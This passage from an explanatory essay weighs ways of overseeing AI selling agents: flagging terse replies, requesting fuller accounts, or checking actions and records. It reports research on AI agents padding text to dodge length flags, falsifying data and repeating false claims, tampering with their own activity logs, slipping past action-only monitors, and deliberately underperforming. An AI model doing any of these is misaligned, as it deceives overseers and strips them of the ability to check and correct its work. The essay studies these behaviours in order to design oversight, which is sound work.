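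Knowing why the agents are terse would also help. Suppose an operator had told 150 of the agents to keep their replies under ten words, and 3 of their transcripts are harmful, the same 2% rate as in the whole collection. If the overseer sets those 150 transcripts aside, 52 terse transcripts remain, of which 3, or 5.8%, are harmful. The likelihood ratio among the remaining 850 transcripts is 3, twice the earlier figure. The 150 agents were told to be brief, so their brevity is not evidence about the agents themselves. Training can have the same effect, since a reward model or a length penalty can make every copy of a model write briefly.

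If developers penalized agents in training for being flagged, the agents could also learn to pad, since adding filler would be an easy way to avoid the penalty. This is an inference about length flags, but one of the methods Lewis-Lim and colleagues used shows that models can learn to hit a length target. Suppose that 3 of the 6 harmful terse agents started padding and no other agent changed. Only 3 of the 199 flagged transcripts, or 1.5%, would then be harmful, and the overseer would do better to choose transcripts at random. The padded transcripts would also take longer to read.

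### Four policies

An overseer could ignore length, flag terse agents, ask for fuller accounts or rely mainly on what agents do:

| Policy | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore length | None | Overlooks an agent that suddenly stops explaining itself |
| Flag terse agents | Reviews of many harmless transcripts | Misses wordy harmful agents and encourages padding |
| Ask any agent for a fuller account when stakes are high | Delay, and more text to check | The account is inaccurate but convincing |
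| Judge actions and records instead of prose | Reliable records, and time or computing power to check them | Can't always tell a mistake from a deliberate act |

Ignoring length works best with random checks, because agents then can't escape inspection by writing more. In the example, random checks find 4 harmful transcripts instead of 6, but that number doesn't fall if agents learn to pad. However, ignoring length discards some information. If an agent that normally writes a page of reasoning before each offer stops writing any, the overseer has a reason to look at what it did next.

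A flag based on such changes would be more useful than one based on a fixed number of words. It would compare each agent with its own past behaviour on similar tasks, so an operator's standing instruction to be brief wouldn't trigger it. It would still raise many false alarms, since an agent may explain less once a task becomes routine. An overseer could use it to choose a few extra transcripts to read, while continuing to check others at random. Keeping the flag out of training would reduce agents' incentive to pad their messages.

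Requests for a fuller account make more sense when they depend on the stakes. AISI notes that an agent's potential for harm grows with its access and the importance of its task. The van company might require every selling agent, terse or not, to explain itself before completing any sale above 1,000 pounds. A wordy agent would get the same request, so padding wouldn't help it avoid scrutiny. This would briefly delay each large sale, and someone or something would have to check the answers.

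An overseer who asks an agent for a fuller account may get wrong answers. AISI found that even models that acknowledged actions it counted as cheating often described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. The Astra system card describes a simulated research task, run by the evaluation company Apollo Research, in which Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs. When asked follow-up questions, however, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or failed to correct them.

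Models can also be wrong about themselves without meaning to deceive. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour from descriptions of situations, and found they understated how often they would behave harmfully. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models guess which texts a teenager had written, then told them the truth and asked them to explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". When it judged texts blind in independent sessions, it had the lowest accuracy of the six and the highest stated confidence. A thoughtful account of an error is therefore poor evidence that a model's judgement is sound.

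Longer accounts can make this worse, because people are bad at noticing false claims and tend to be persuaded more by messages that make more claims. An open question such as "Please explain your offer in detail" invites such a message. A narrower request, such as "List every fault you know of, and the document that mentions it," is safer. An agent hiding the clutch fault must either disclose it or leave it off a list it presents as complete. The overseer can check even a short list for omissions by comparing it with the inspection report.

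Under the fourth policy, overseers directly check the inspection report, the agreed price and the log of the agent's actions. This treats the six-word message and the three paragraphs alike, so an agent gains nothing by changing its style. The policy requires records that the agent can't alter. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that OpenAI's agents had tried to tamper with their own activity logs, although their reasoning remained transparent as they did so. Checking everything also takes a lot of resources. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with external tools and says that this takes a significant amount of computing power.

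OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive acts would be obvious to a monitor that saw only an agent's actions. But 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models got past an action-only monitor in a simulated test much more often than earlier ones. The comparison covers only attempts the models made, and one of the most successful models refused in 64% of its runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

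Monitors that see both actions and reasoning have done better than monitors that see only one. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor that saw both and was set to tolerate many false alarms caught almost all the sabotage. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming, since deliberate failure can look just like a lack of ability.

The van company would have the same difficulty with an agent that sold for 4,000 pounds to a buyer who would have paid 4,400. The records would show a poor price, but not whether the agent had bargained badly or favoured the buyer. The agent's written reasoning could be incomplete or wrong, but it might show which, so an overseer who judged only actions and records would ignore useful evidence.
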